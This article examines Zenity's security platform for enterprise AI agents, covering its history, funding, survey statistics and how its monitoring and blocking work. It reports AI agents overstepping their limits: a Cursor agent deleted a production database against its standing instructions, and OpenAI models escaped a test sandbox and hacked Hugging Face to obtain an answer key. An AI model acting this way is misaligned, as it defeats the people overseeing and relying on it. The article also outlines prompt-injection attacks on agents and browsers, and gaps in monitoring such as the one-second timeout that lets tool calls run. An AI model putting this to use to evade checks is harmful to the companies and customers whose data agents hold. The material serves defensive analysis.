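# Zenity's platform for AI agent security

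## From employee-built apps to AI agents: what Zenity sells and why

Zenity is an Israeli company that sells security software for the AI agents that large organisations run. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through connected tools, often with an employee's or a service's access rights. A customer-service agent might read an emailed complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and write the reply. Non-programmers build many such agents on low-code or no-code platforms, which let them assemble apps and automations from ready-made parts. With Microsoft Power Platform, for example, an office manager could make an app that collects expense claims and forwards them for approval.

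Zenity's software lists an organisation's agents and keeps checking how their owners have set them up, what data they can reach and who may use them. Security teams call these checks posture management. The software also monitors agents at work, and Zenity (2026) says it can allow, change or block an action before it happens. The company says the software covers products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini; coding agents such as Claude, Codex and Cursor; and agents that companies build themselves on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Most public descriptions of the software come from Zenity or its investors. In December 2026 the network and security company F5 agreed to buy Zenity (Otto, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, 2026).

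### How the product changed its subject

Ben Kliger and Michael Bargury founded Zenity in 2021 and run it as chief executive and chief technology officer. Both had served in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, and had worked in Microsoft's Azure and cloud security teams, according to Calcalist's *Zenity comes out of stealth with $5 million Seed round* (2021). At Microsoft they saw how much organisations struggled to govern apps that employees made for themselves.

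An employee with no training could build a working app by drag and drop in minutes and unknowingly expose customer data to unauthorized people. Zenity's first product addressed this risk. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity raises $5M in seed funding* (2021) described software that continuously scanned each app's components, assessed its logic, security settings, permissions and data flows, and notified the customer of policy violations.

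Then language models reached the same platforms. Zenity dates its support for copilots, the AI assistants inside business software, to November 2023, and its support for Microsoft 365 Copilot to May 2024. Microsoft's venture arm, M12, invested that July. By October 2024 the company was raising money to "secure agentic AI", although the description of itself at the foot of the same release, from Zenity (2024), was still an "agent-less application security platform for enterprise Copilots and Low-Code development". (Agent-less here has an older meaning: the customer installs no monitoring program on its machines.)

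| Date | Round | Lead investors | What Zenity said it secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $5m seed | Vertex Ventures, UpWest | Low-code and no-code apps |
| September 2023 | $16.5m Series A | Intel Capital | Low-code and no-code apps and automations |
| October 2024 | $38m Series B | Third Point Ventures, DTCP | Agentic AI, copilots and low-code apps |
| August 2026 | $125m Series C | Norwest | AI agents |

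The last round brought Zenity's total funding to about $185m, according to Calcalist's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C*. Kliger told the paper that Zenity had annual revenue in the tens of millions of dollars and had tripled it in each of the past two years. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) put Zenity's valuation in that round at $500m.

Much of what was true of employee-built apps is also true of AI agents. Most of the builders still work outside the IT department. "Everyone is now a developer", Bargury said in a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Israeli security governance platform startup Zenity raises $16.5M* (2023), adding that such builders bypass the process in which professional developers review and test code before release. Ready-made connectors still link what they build to mail, files and databases, often with borrowed access rights.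 In Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey funded by the identity-security vendor Aembit, more than half of respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need.

Even the sales argument predates the agents. Intel Capital's *Secure Low-Code/ No Code App Development* had already described employees' apps as a new attack surface (the set of all points where an attacker could get into a system or influence it) for which existing testing tools were unsuited. The investors' case stayed the same for agents, which could be a reason for suspicion, but the two kinds of software do differ. An office manager who makes an expenses app fixes its steps in advance, so a scanner can examine them, whereas an agent's model picks the steps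 anew each time.

### The argument for a new attack surface

Zenity's case rests on the fact that agents take actions, whereas a chatbot produces text that a person usually reads before anything happens. Suppose a support agent has permission to read customer records and send email, both of which it needs for its job. An outsider sends a message containing text that the agent obeys as an instruction instead of treating it as a customer's question, which is called prompt injection. The agent looks up other customers' records and emails them out. The employee in charge, who had only asked the agent to deal with the day's messages, is told that the work is done.

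Filters on the employee's prompt and the reply would find nothing to catch here. A filter on the incoming message would have to distinguish an instruction from ordinary text, however the attacker worded it. The harm comes from the lookup followed by the email, and the employee's company allows each step. Zenity therefore assesses risk by an agent's cumulative behaviour rather than by a single prompt. Kliger told Gordon (2026), in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round*, that Zenity looks "into the engine", at what agents do behind the scenes.

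On this view, older security tools have a similar gap. Code scanners need code, and an agent may consist mostly of settings and written instructions. Laptop security tools record programs and files on the laptop, but an agent from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building product, runs on Microsoft's servers. Cloud-configuration tools can report that a storage folder is open to the public, but they don't record the decisions that led an agent to copy a file there. Products for managing machine identities can show which credential an agent used for a request, but not whether the request served the agent's task. Zenity says all these tools fall short because their makers designed them to solve a different problem. That is a fair account of how the tools began, but it leaves open whether their makers can extend them.

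Zenity sums up the argument as "Allowed is not the same as aligned." Its main example is an incident at the company PocketOS, where a coding agent in Cursor was working on a legitimate task when it broke the rules in its standing instructions and deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. The incident shows that written instructions are a weak restraint. But the agent also had the power to delete the database and its backups, and narrower permissions would have prevented the loss without anyone having to judge what the agent was trying to do.

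Gordon also reported a case that is harder for Kliger's critics to dismiss. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, found a vulnerability that gave them internet access, and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get the answer key to a test. Nobody had granted them that access. The models were undergoing a cybersecurity test and included one that OpenAI had not released, so the case is quite different from an office agent filing expenses. But it is evidence against the assumption that an agent will stay within the permissions its owner sets.

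### Zenity's counts and the survey it paid for

In early 2025, Zenity's home page, *Secure AI Agents Everywhere*, said that the average enterprise had over 80,000 "agents, apps, and automations" and that 62.1% of agents and apps had at least one security violation. Both figures appear to come from a study that Zenity released in September 2024. The release, which CIO Influence carried as *Zenity Research Finds 62 Percent of Copilots and Low-Code Apps Contain Security*, said that the average large enterprise had close to 80,000 "apps and copilots", with roughly 50,000 vulnerabilities among them. Only about 2,600 of the apps and copilots, or some 3%, were active copilots that the organisation had developed on low-code platforms. A month later, Zenity's funding announcement described the same 80,000 as "AI agents, apps, and automations".

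So the large number is mostly a count of ordinary low-code apps. Counts of agents alone are far lower. Companies in Jitterbit's *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026), a survey by a seller of integration software, reported an average of 28 agents. The two vendors drew on different companies and counted different things.

The sample is also hard to judge. On its page for *The State of Enterprise Copilots and Low-Code Development*, Zenity says it gathered data over a year from "many of the world's largest organizations", but doesn't say how many or how it chose them. They were probably customers, since Zenity needs access to a company's platforms to scan them, and a company that buys a low-code security product is likely to have more low-code apps than most. Zenity sorted the risks using a list of common low-code weaknesses from OWASP, a software-security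 non-profit, and had itself helped lead the work on that list.

The 62.1% is also close to the 62.5% that results from dividing 50,000 vulnerabilities by 80,000 apps. This may be a coincidence, but it makes it unclear whether Zenity counted apps that had a flaw or flaws per hundred apps. The two measures agree only if no app has more than one flaw. The more useful figure in the release is probably that organisations had overshared 63% of their copilots, either inside the company or with the public.

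The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals online about AI agents in September and November 2025. Its report, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), found that 53% of organisations had had agents exceed their intended permissions, and that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the CSA's analysts, who then analysed the answers.

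In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), the 53% are organisations whose agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", which is milder than the headline. Only 8% of respondents answered "never". Kliger concluded from this that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", but that counts everyone who did not answer "never" as having a routine problem. The true rate could also be higher or lower than the survey found. Some 44% of respondents had low or no confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents, so many were estimating something they could not observe well.

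Five days after that release, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced another survey, paid for by a different vendor, Token Security, in which 65% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year. The 18-point gap between the organisation's two surveys suggests that these figures give only a rough order of magnitude.

Zenity gives two examples of an agent exceeding its permissions. A procurement agent that was supposed to research vendors sends one of them a request for a quote, and a support agent meant for looking things up starts to modify records. Both agents had the access to do this because their owners had granted more than they intended. That is an old mistake, but a conventional script would not have used the extra access on its own initiative, as the model did.

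### What Zenity's researchers demonstrated

The evidence that outsiders can exploit agents is firmer, because researchers at Zenity Labs, the company's research arm, did it to working products, and several of the makers responded with fixes. The researchers presented the attacks, called AgentFlayer, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* listed ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Cursor, Gemini and Salesforce Einstein as the targets. The researchers got in through everyday items such as a shared document or a support case, and could then reach whatever the agent could reach. In the demonstrations they took a company's whole customer database and secret keys from a victim's Google Drive, and diverted a firm's correspondence with its customers.

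Zenity said that OpenAI and Microsoft had patched the weaknesses in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio, but that the other vendors had declined to fix theirs. Salesforce and Google disputed this. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025, before the conference, and Google said that it had recently deployed layered defences against this type of attack. Google added that criminals rarely used prompt injection. That was the view of an affected company in 2025, but demonstrating an attack does not show how often attackers use it.

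In March 2026 Zenity Labs published findings on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can carry out tasks on web pages. The attack started with a calendar invitation. Zenity calls it zero-click, though the user must first ask the agent to handle the invitation. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) reported that the agent could then leak files from the user's computer or, if the user was signed in to the password manager 1Password, expose stored passwords and give an attacker control of the account. The user still saw the expected result.

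Perplexity changed the browser's code to block access to local files, then shipped a second fix in February 2026 after the researchers got around the first. 1Password attributed the root cause to Perplexity's browser, but added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before the program fills in a password. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* noted that users must turn on these protections themselves, and that multi-factor login would have prevented the account takeover but not the theft of individual passwords.

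In Zenity's announcement (2026), Bargury said, "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." Later work gives this some support. According to the incident summary in OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), Zenity Labs reported similar weaknesses in August 2026 in browsers from Perplexity, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. One team's carelessness is a poor explanation for a weakness shared by five competing developers. Yet the remedies in the Comet case were conventional, and Zenity's own researchers praised the block on local files because it took the decision away from the language model.

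### The case for familiar controls

Zenity's critics have such remedies in mind when they say that agents mainly need established identity and access controls, properly applied. *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this case. Companies let agents use employees' passwords, give them keys that never expire, grant them far more access than their tasks need, and then rely on a person to approve each risky step. NIST says many of these problems have troubled identity management for decades. It advises giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, with short-lived credentials that cover only the current task.

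Other public bodies take a similar view. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. Enterprise Security Tech reported that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends giving every agent a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges.

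Zenity does not reject any of this. It agrees that least privilege, the rule of giving each user or program only the access it needs, has worked for decades, but says it is difficult to apply to agents. Zenity would probably reply to NIST that the support agent from the earlier example would pass every test, because it has its own identity, a fresh credential and only two permissions, yet could still mail out the customer records. SANS, a security training organisation that does not compete with Zenity, similarly says that a hijacked agent can present a valid identity, a trusted device and a normal network address, and that none of these checks shows what the agent is trying to do.

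NIST also concedes part of this, warning that agents can pursue several unpredictable paths to a goal, and that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or a forgotten credential to widen its access. It is also wary of the usual fallback, human approval, because people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than the phrase "new attack surface" implies. Excess permissions, oversharing and permanent keys would endanger a company whatever software it used. Agents add two risks. They can treat data as instructions, so anyone who can email a company has some means of influencing software inside it. Their route from a task to an action also varies from one run to the next, so no reviewer can inspect it beforehand. In the Comet case, the calendar invitation was an example of the new risks, but the size of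 the loss depended on older ones, namely an unlocked password vault and open access to local files.

This is a reason to reduce access first. Narrower permissions limit the damage from an injected instruction even when nobody notices it, whereas judging an agent's intent helps only when the judgement is correct. But there is a limit to how much access can be removed, because an agent that must read customer records and send email will always be able to leak those records.

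## Finding the agents and correcting their settings

A security team can't reduce an agent's access until it knows the agent exists. At a hypothetical retailer, someone in customer service has used Copilot Studio to build a support agent that the security team doesn't know about. The agent starts whenever an email arrives in the support inbox, and it can read every customer record and send mail to any outside address.

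### Building the inventory

Zenity would find this agent through Microsoft's own interfaces. An administrator at the retailer approves Zenity's application for the company's tenant, its separate area of Microsoft's cloud, and the application then reads the settings of what employees have built there. Zenity's *AI Agent Security & Governance Platform* divides agents into three groups, and Zenity connects to each differently:

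- For agents inside business software, it uses the interfaces that the platform owner, here Microsoft, provides.
- For agents that a company builds itself on a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, the customer gives it access to the cloud account.
- For agents on employees' devices, such as the coding agent Claude Code, the customer installs a monitoring program on each machine.

According to Zenity's *Copilot Studio User-Guide*, the software records who created a Copilot Studio agent, its sign-in setting, the people and groups with access, and the data connections and automations it uses. The software also records whether the whole organisation, or anyone in the world, can talk to the agent.

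Some of this information is hidden even from the agent's owner. Zenity (2026) explains in its release notes that a colleague with view-only access to a Copilot Studio agent could create a trigger for it in Power Automate, Microsoft's automation tool, and the owner would not see it. Zenity matches such triggers to their agents, and since January 2026 it has also mapped links between agents that Copilot Studio does not display.

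The connection creates its own risk because of the access Zenity receives. According to Zenity's *Microsoft Tenant Integration Using Managed Application Consent*, Zenity needs permission to read audit logs and employees' exchanges with Copilot, and takes the System Administrator role in every Power Platform environment. It presumably wants that role partly to correct agents' settings, since listing agents requires less access. Rencore's *Copilot Studio consent*, for example, describes a governance product that scans Copilot Studio with read-only access.

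Customers can instead register their own application for the connection. Zenity's *Microsoft Tenant Integration via Service Principal* tells them to give the application a secret key that lasts 24 months, although NIST recommends short-lived credentials for agents. Anyone who stole the key would have an administrator's control over the agents that Zenity protects.

Zenity can list only what its connections reach. If the retailer has a subsidiary with a separate Microsoft tenant, the subsidiary's agents stay off the list until someone connects that tenant. The ChatGPT connection that Zenity describes covers one company workspace, so it would miss an employee who pastes complaints into a personal account. The monitoring program might catch this on a work laptop, but not on the employee's own phone. The program runs on Windows and macOS, and Zenity says administrators must configure it by hand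 for copies of Claude Code that run in the Linux environment inside Windows.

On Amazon Bedrock, files in the customer's storage can describe the tools that an agent may call. Zenity advises customers to let it read all their storage at first and narrow the access later, but any storage they leave out will be "invisible to Zenity". Customers must therefore either give a supplier broad access or accept an incomplete inventory.

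Platform owners also decide what information to release. NeuralTrust, another security vendor, says Microsoft does not provide per-user figures for individual Copilot Studio agents. In 2024, Zenity withdrew a label for apps generated by Copilot because Microsoft's interface was too unreliable to support it.

Cost could leave further gaps. AWS Marketplace's *Zenity AI Security & Governance Platform for Security Hub Extended* gives a list price of $130 a month for each resource Zenity tracks. At that price, 1,000 resources would cost $1.56m a year, so a customer without a discount has a reason to leave less important platforms unconnected.

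### Rules and repairs

Once the support agent is in the inventory, Zenity compares its settings with a set of rules. Many of the rules look for one of four faults:

| Fault | Example from Zenity's rules |
|---|---|
| Excess permissions | A custom version of ChatGPT performs a business-critical operation with its author's credentials |
| Oversharing | The entire organisation can use a custom version of ChatGPT |
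| Embedded secrets | A Bedrock agent's instructions contain a password or key |
| Missing authentication | A Salesforce agent accepts chats from people who have not signed in |

The support agent would probably break a rule that Zenity added in January 2025. The rule covers potentially sensitive agents that anonymous people can manipulate through email, and Zenity's example was a customer-support inbox.

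Excess permissions are the hardest of these faults to define. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can modify a database but only needs to read it. Zenity can find the permission in the settings, but someone has to judge whether the agent needs it. The support agent can read all customer records, and at first sight it needs this access because any customer might write in.

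Zenity maps its rules to OWASP's lists of common weaknesses and to the catalogues of attack techniques kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. This lets a security team report agents' flaws in terms it already uses for other software. The mapping doesn't show that the rules are accurate, and Zenity acknowledges that some are not. Its *Platform User Guide* warns that new rules, which it labels as previews, may raise more false alarms, and recommends against acting on them immediately. In August 2024 Zenity announced that it would retire ten rules, citing a relatively high rate of false alarms.

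Security staff can repair many faults with one click or set up a playbook, an automated sequence that starts when Zenity finds a particular violation. They can remove everyone's access except the main owner's, require users to sign in, or delete the agent. Zenity marks some rules as suitable for "silent remediation", meaning the repair needs no action from the user.

Whether to automate a repair depends mainly on who relies on the current setting. Removing a contractor's access after the project has ended probably harms nobody, and the team can restore it in a minute. But removing a password from an agent's instructions stops the agent from working until someone gives it another way to sign in, and the team must still change the password because other people may have copied it. Zenity suggests that resources that have not run for 12 months are good candidates for removal, but an agent that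 helps with the annual accounts could easily sit idle that long and still be needed.

Zenity offers a ready-made playbook that stops all automations that anonymous senders could manipulate. Using it on the support agent would shut down the service, because the agent's job is to answer email from strangers.

A playbook can instead ask the maker first. In one example in Zenity's guide, a playbook emails the maker of a risky connection, waits seven days, emails again, waits another seven days, and deletes the connection if the violation is still there. This gives the maker a chance to object, but the risk remains for two weeks. Business Wire reported an integration that also lets customers send repairs through ServiceNow, a system many IT departments use to manage their work.

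A reasonable policy would be to automate repairs that are easy to reverse and don't interrupt current work, and to ask the owner about the rest. Where outsiders can reach customer data, the deadline should be hours, not weeks. Zenity lets customers see how many violations a playbook would affect and try it on a handful first, which seems worth doing for any repair that deletes something.

### Ranking the exposure paths

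A large company could still have thousands of open violations, and their severity is a poor indicator of which matter most. Zenity gives each rule a severity using CVSS, a standard scale for software vulnerabilities, so oversharing starts with the same severity whether the agent reads customer records or the canteen menu. Zenity's guide adds a separate score for a resource's importance to the business, but neither score shows whether several weaknesses connect.

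AI Exposure Management, Zenity's product for this problem, joins findings into exposure paths, which are chains of weaknesses that would let an attacker get from an entry point to valuable data or actions. According to Zenity's *Predicting Agent Risk Isn’t the Same As Proving It*, the product checks which paths are reachable, scores each from 0 to 100 and supplies a fix customers can apply in Boundaries, Zenity's rule engine for agents' actions.

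Zenity says it regularly finds paths like the support agent's, in which an untrusted email starts the agent, and the agent looks up sensitive data and sends it outside. The retailer wanted each of these abilities, so it has to decide which to give up.

| Change | Effect on the path | Cost to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept email only from known customers | Keeps out strangers, but not a dishonest customer or a hacked account | New customers get no answer |
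| Reply only to the original sender | Does not help if the attacker sent the email | Almost none |
| Let the agent read only the sender's record | Limits the loss to one customer's data | The owner must rebuild the lookup |
| Let the agent write drafts that an employee sends | Stops mail from leaving automatically | Staff time on every message |

The single change that breaks the path is to remove the agent's ability to send mail and have it write drafts instead. If 400 emails arrive each day and an employee spends a minute on each draft, reviewing them takes the retailer almost seven hours a day. The employee also has to read the drafts carefully. They would be unlikely to miss hundreds of customers' records in a message, but they might miss a single wrong address.

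The retailer could therefore use drafts while the owner rebuilds the lookup. The new version should take the sender's address directly from the mail system and open only the matching record. If the model still selected the record, an injected instruction could make it open someone else's. Once replies also go only to that address, an attacker who forges a customer's address gains little, because the answer goes to the real customer. The agent can then send its own mail again.

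### What Zenity means by "validated"

Zenity does not explain publicly how it validates a path. It might check the settings to confirm that an email can start the agent, that the agent can open the records, and that its mail tool accepts outside addresses. Or it might send the agent a harmless test attack and see whether data leaves. A successful test attack would be much stronger evidence than a settings check, because the model may not follow an injected instruction, or may follow it only one time in fifty.

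Zenity appears to find attack paths by checking settings, although its marketing contrasts "predicting" with "proving", which suggests that it runs real tests. The company says it correlates identity, data and behaviour to find paths that are "reachable end-to-end", and its older guide to Copilot Studio derives the "path to exploit" from an agent's configuration. Microsoft is clearer about its own exposure product, which it says generates paths from collected data and simulates attacks.

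Checking settings is still useful because it removes alarms about paths that nobody could follow, but it depends on a complete inventory. Zenity's default view shows only complete paths. If the support agent could not send mail itself, it might still pass records to a second agent that sent them out. If that second agent ran on an Amazon account that the retailer had not connected to Zenity, Zenity would have no evidence of the last step, and the path might never appear.

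Zenity says that the same input always produces the same score for a path, which helps a team defend its priorities to an auditor. But a repeatable score can still be inaccurate. To show that the scores are accurate, Zenity would need testers to attack a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring paths and report how often they succeeded. Its product description includes no such test and doesn't give the formula for calculating the score. In *Agentic Exposure Management*, an article for Zenity, Durutlic recommends ranking agents by factors such as data sensitivity, privilege and business impact, but doesn't say how to weigh them.

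Zenity may also close an exposure issue while the path is still open. It automatically resolves the issue when the customer resolves at least one of the violations behind it. That is correct if the path depends on every one of them. But suppose one of the violations was that the support agent used its creator's credentials. The owner could replace them with a service account that has the same access, and the path would still be open. The manual doesn't mention rechecking the whole path before the issue closes.

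### The customer results

Zenity reports large improvements at customers it identifies only by industry and size. Zenity's *Secure AI Agents Before They Run* reports that a technology company among the 20 largest in the US fixed 90% of its existing vulnerabilities in four months with two full-time staff. A large financial company achieved an "80% risk reduction" across more than 150,000 resources, and a consulting firm automatically repaired 95% of its high-risk violations.

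The two-person team is probably the most informative detail, because it suggests that automatic repair can fix far more faults than staff could by hand. But Zenity does not give the starting counts or define "vulnerabilities" and "risk". Many of the 150,000 resources are probably not agents, as with Zenity's count of 80,000. A company could also get most of the way to 90% by deleting apps that nobody used, which is sensible but might prevent few attacks.

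The 90% also covers only vulnerabilities that already existed. Zenity says the same company's tenant grew by 280% in 12 months. If the company had started with 10,000 vulnerabilities, it would have fixed 9,000. But if the new apps and agents had flaws at the old rate, that growth would have added 28,000. Zenity may have caught most of those too, but the 90% doesn't include them. There is little outside evidence. The AWS Marketplace listing has no customer reviews, and AWS does not vouch for vendors' descriptions.

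Even a well-documented fall in violations does not necessarily mean fewer incidents, and part of the fall can come from how Zenity counts violations. Its dashboard for low-code apps excludes violations that the customer has exempted as false alarms or accepted risks, and when Zenity retires a rule, it also removes that rule's violations. In January 2026, Zenity also replaced several rules on excessive access with versions that count each member of a group instead of treating the group as one user. Such a change can alter a customer's total even if its agents stay the same.

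An attacker needs only one open path. If the retailer fixed 9,999 of 10,000 violations but not the support agent's, it could report a 99.99% improvement even though a stranger could still get the agent to email out customer records. To find out whether it was safer, the retailer would have to track incidents over time or hire testers to attack its agents before and after the repairs.

An agent with no violations can also cause harm. The rebuilt support agent might read only the right record and still promise a customer a refund that the retailer doesn't owe. Durutlic calls posture "necessary but not sufficient" and recommends that companies also monitor what their agents do.

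## Stopping a harmful action while an agent is running

Zenity raises alerts based on the logs that platforms keep of their agents' work, but an alert can't undo an action such as the retailer's support agent emailing customer records to a stranger. On some platforms, Zenity can also make an agent wait for a check before it acts, which security teams call inline enforcement. Zenity describes both as "real time", so a buyer has to ask which it offers on a given platform.

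According to Zenity's *AI Detection & Response*, activity data reaches Zenity within minutes. A team that reacts at once can still disable the agent, or change a leaked password before anyone uses it. Alerts also don't make the agent wait, and a false alert wastes an analyst's time without interrupting a customer. Alerts alone are probably enough for an agent that summarises public documents, but not for one that can email strangers.

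### One action, from trigger to log

Microsoft documents how the check works in Copilot Studio. For example, when an email triggers the unrepaired support agent, the language model reads it and plans to look up the customer's order and then send a reply. Each step is a tool call, a request to run a function with specific inputs, such as "send email" with an address and a text.

Before Copilot Studio runs the tool, it sends the proposed call to an outside security provider, if the customer has connected one. Microsoft lists what the provider receives:

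- the user's recent prompt and the latest chat history
- the outputs of tools the agent has already used
- the identity of the agent, the user, the user's tenant and any trigger
- the proposed tool, its inputs and the model's reason for choosing it

This is a lot of company data, and Microsoft warns that the provider may process and store it outside the customer's region.

In Microsoft's example for developers, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent proposes the right tool and main address, but the blind-copy field contains an outsider's address, so the provider has to read the inputs as well as the request. The provider returns true or false for whether to block the call and can add a reason, in this case the blind-copy address. If it allows the call, the email goes out and the user notices nothing. If it blocks the call, the agent stops and tells the user. Microsoft keeps logs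 that administrators can use to judge the provider's performance.

If the provider doesn't answer within one second, Copilot Studio runs the tool by default, so an outage at Zenity would remove the protection while the agents kept working. An administrator can choose to block the tool instead, but then the same outage would stop every tool call. Administrators choose separately for each Power Platform environment, so the retailer could put the support agent in an environment that blocks and leave an agent that reads out the canteen menu in one that allows. The retailer should test the setting by delaying an answer, because Microsoft's developer instructions mention only that a late answer counts as "allow".

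Copilot Studio skips the check for its older "classic" agents. For other agents, Zenity can block tool calls but not ordinary chat messages, according to its *Inline Prevention*. Zenity says it also inspects a tool's response before the user sees it. But *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, a manual from the rival security company CrowdStrike, says Copilot Studio contacts the provider before a tool runs, not after. This fits Microsoft's description, in which the provider receives a tool's output along with the agent's next proposed call. If an agent looks up a salary and shows it in the chat without proposing another call, Zenity would probably learn of the salary too late to hold it back.

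### What each platform lets Zenity stop

Microsoft decides when Copilot Studio calls Zenity, what it sends, how long it waits and which responses it accepts. Other platform owners also set these terms for their own products, and some mainly offer a record of past activity. For example, Zenity connects to ChatGPT Enterprise through OpenAI's Compliance API, which gives companies access to records of how their employees use the product.

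| Platform | Where Zenity gets its data | Can it stop an action beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Microsoft's request before each tool call, plus activity records | Yes, but only tool calls |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft's transcripts and audit logs | Documented for alerts, not for blocking |
| Salesforce Agentforce | An authorised connection to the company's Salesforce account | Zenity advertises it, but its manual doesn't list it |
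| ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI's Compliance API | Zenity advertises it, but its manual lists only alerts |
| Claude Enterprise | Anthropic's Compliance API and inference hooks | Yes, through the hooks |
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents | A role in the customer's AWS account, documented for Bedrock in general | Zenity advertises it for Bedrock; otherwise the customer's developers must build in the check |

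Zenity promises in *The Runtime Boundary for Autonomous AI* that a customer can write a rule once and have it enforced on Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Agentforce, Bedrock, coding agents and agents the customer built itself. But Zenity's manual lists blocking as available for only three products: Copilot Studio, Azure AI Foundry and Cursor. The manual may be out of date, or "enforced" may sometimes mean only that Zenity sends an alert. Buyers could check by asking Zenity to block a harmless test action on each platform they use.

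For agents that a company builds itself, Zenity offers an engine that receives a prompt, tool call or data retrieval and returns "allow" or "deny". The company's developers control this check, so if they forget to send one kind of tool call to the engine, Zenity can't block it.

The limits on blocking can change quickly, as they have for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026), from 5 August Claude Enterprise customers could have an outside server approve or refuse each prompt and each tool's response before the model receives it. This can keep a hidden instruction from reaching the model, but checking a tool's response is too late to stop the tool's action, such as sending an email. A later update lets security teams check tool calls before they run, and Zenity supports it, according to a summary in Zenity's *Claude's Agents Are Already Running Across Your Enterprise*.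 The manual still describes blocking for Claude Code as "Coming Soon", but it may be out of date.

Check Point's *Claude Inference Hooks Integration* notes that the hooks are unavailable for Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. A company could therefore use them to stop an action when its staff use Claude Enterprise, but not when its own software uses the same model through Amazon.

Zenity announced wider Microsoft coverage on 17 November 2026. 林 (2026), in *防堵企業 AI 越權存取 Zenity 全面擴大微軟生態系安全防護*, reported that it includes Copilot Studio, Copilot Cowork, the Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry), where developers build their own agents. It also includes the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and Claude Enterprise when employees use it inside Microsoft 365. 林 mentions blocking specifically for GitHub Copilot and Claude. Zenity also sends alerts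 to Sentinel, Microsoft's security incident system, and supplies data that Microsoft uses to calculate a changing risk level for each supported agent. The alerts and risk levels help staff investigate, but don't stop an action by themselves.

Even where Zenity can block harmful actions, it may not block every type at first. The inline blocking it announced for Foundry in March 2026 covered leaks of sensitive data and passwords, but Zenity marked tool misuse as "coming soon".

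Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, acknowledged this general limit in a blog post that Otto quoted: "Zenity alone can enforce to the extent of its integrations." Anand had a reason to say so, because F5 sells a complementary product that checks the traffic between agents and the apps, models and data they use. But the platform owners' documentation supports his claim. F5's method has a similar limit, since it can check only traffic that passes through F5's products.

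### Boundaries: from a sentence to a rule

A member of the security team adds a rule to Boundaries, Zenity's rule engine, by describing it in ordinary language. An AI assistant drafts the rule in a form the engine can apply, and the person reviews and edits the draft. The engine warns of rules that duplicate or contradict existing ones. When an agent proposes an action, Boundaries checks it against the rules, taking into account who is acting, for whom, and what has already happened in the session. It then allows the action, blocks it, or shuts the agent down.

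The drafting step can go wrong even when the assistant does exactly as asked. Suppose the retailer's security team writes that agents must not send customer data outside the company, meaning that they must not send one customer's data to someone else. Applied literally, the rule would also stop the support agent from telling customers when their parcels will arrive. *Why Every AI Agent Needs a Runtime Boundary*, an article by Wise for Zenity, recommends running new rules in a detection-only mode first, which records every match without blocking anything. With 400 emails a day, the retailer would notice this mistake within hours. But a trial is a poor test of whether the rule catches attacks, because none may occur during it.

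Wise gives the example of a financial firm that blocks any agent message naming a confidential project. If the project's name is an ordinary word, the rule will block unrelated messages, and it will miss a message that describes the project without naming it. The same firm stops any agent whose registered human owner is no longer active. That rule seems sensible, but it would stop the payroll department's agent if its owner resigned, so the department should know about the rule in advance.

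Shutting down a whole agent is much more drastic than blocking one action, and Wise would reserve it for active incidents. Wise also says that agents operating within policy "never notice the boundary is there", which assumes that the rules never block a permitted action by mistake.

Zenity has said that it can change an action as well as allow or block it. In Copilot Studio the outside check can't do this, because Microsoft's reply format has no place for a corrected action. CrowdStrike tells its customers that if they choose a rule that alters content, the product only reports the match and the original call goes ahead. A Zenity customer who wants card numbers removed from outgoing mail should make sure that the fallback is to block the message.

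#### Fixed rules and judgements of intent

Boundaries supposedly combines "deterministic" control with an understanding of intent. Zenity uses "deterministic" for rules that always give the same answer for the same facts, such as a list of permitted recipient domains. It calls the results of its language-model detections "probabilistic", because a model can misjudge whether an agent has departed from the user's request.

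A product can contain both. For example, a fixed rule could block any action whose purpose differs from what the user asked for, but something must first decide whether the purposes differ. If that decision is wrong, the rule will still enforce it.

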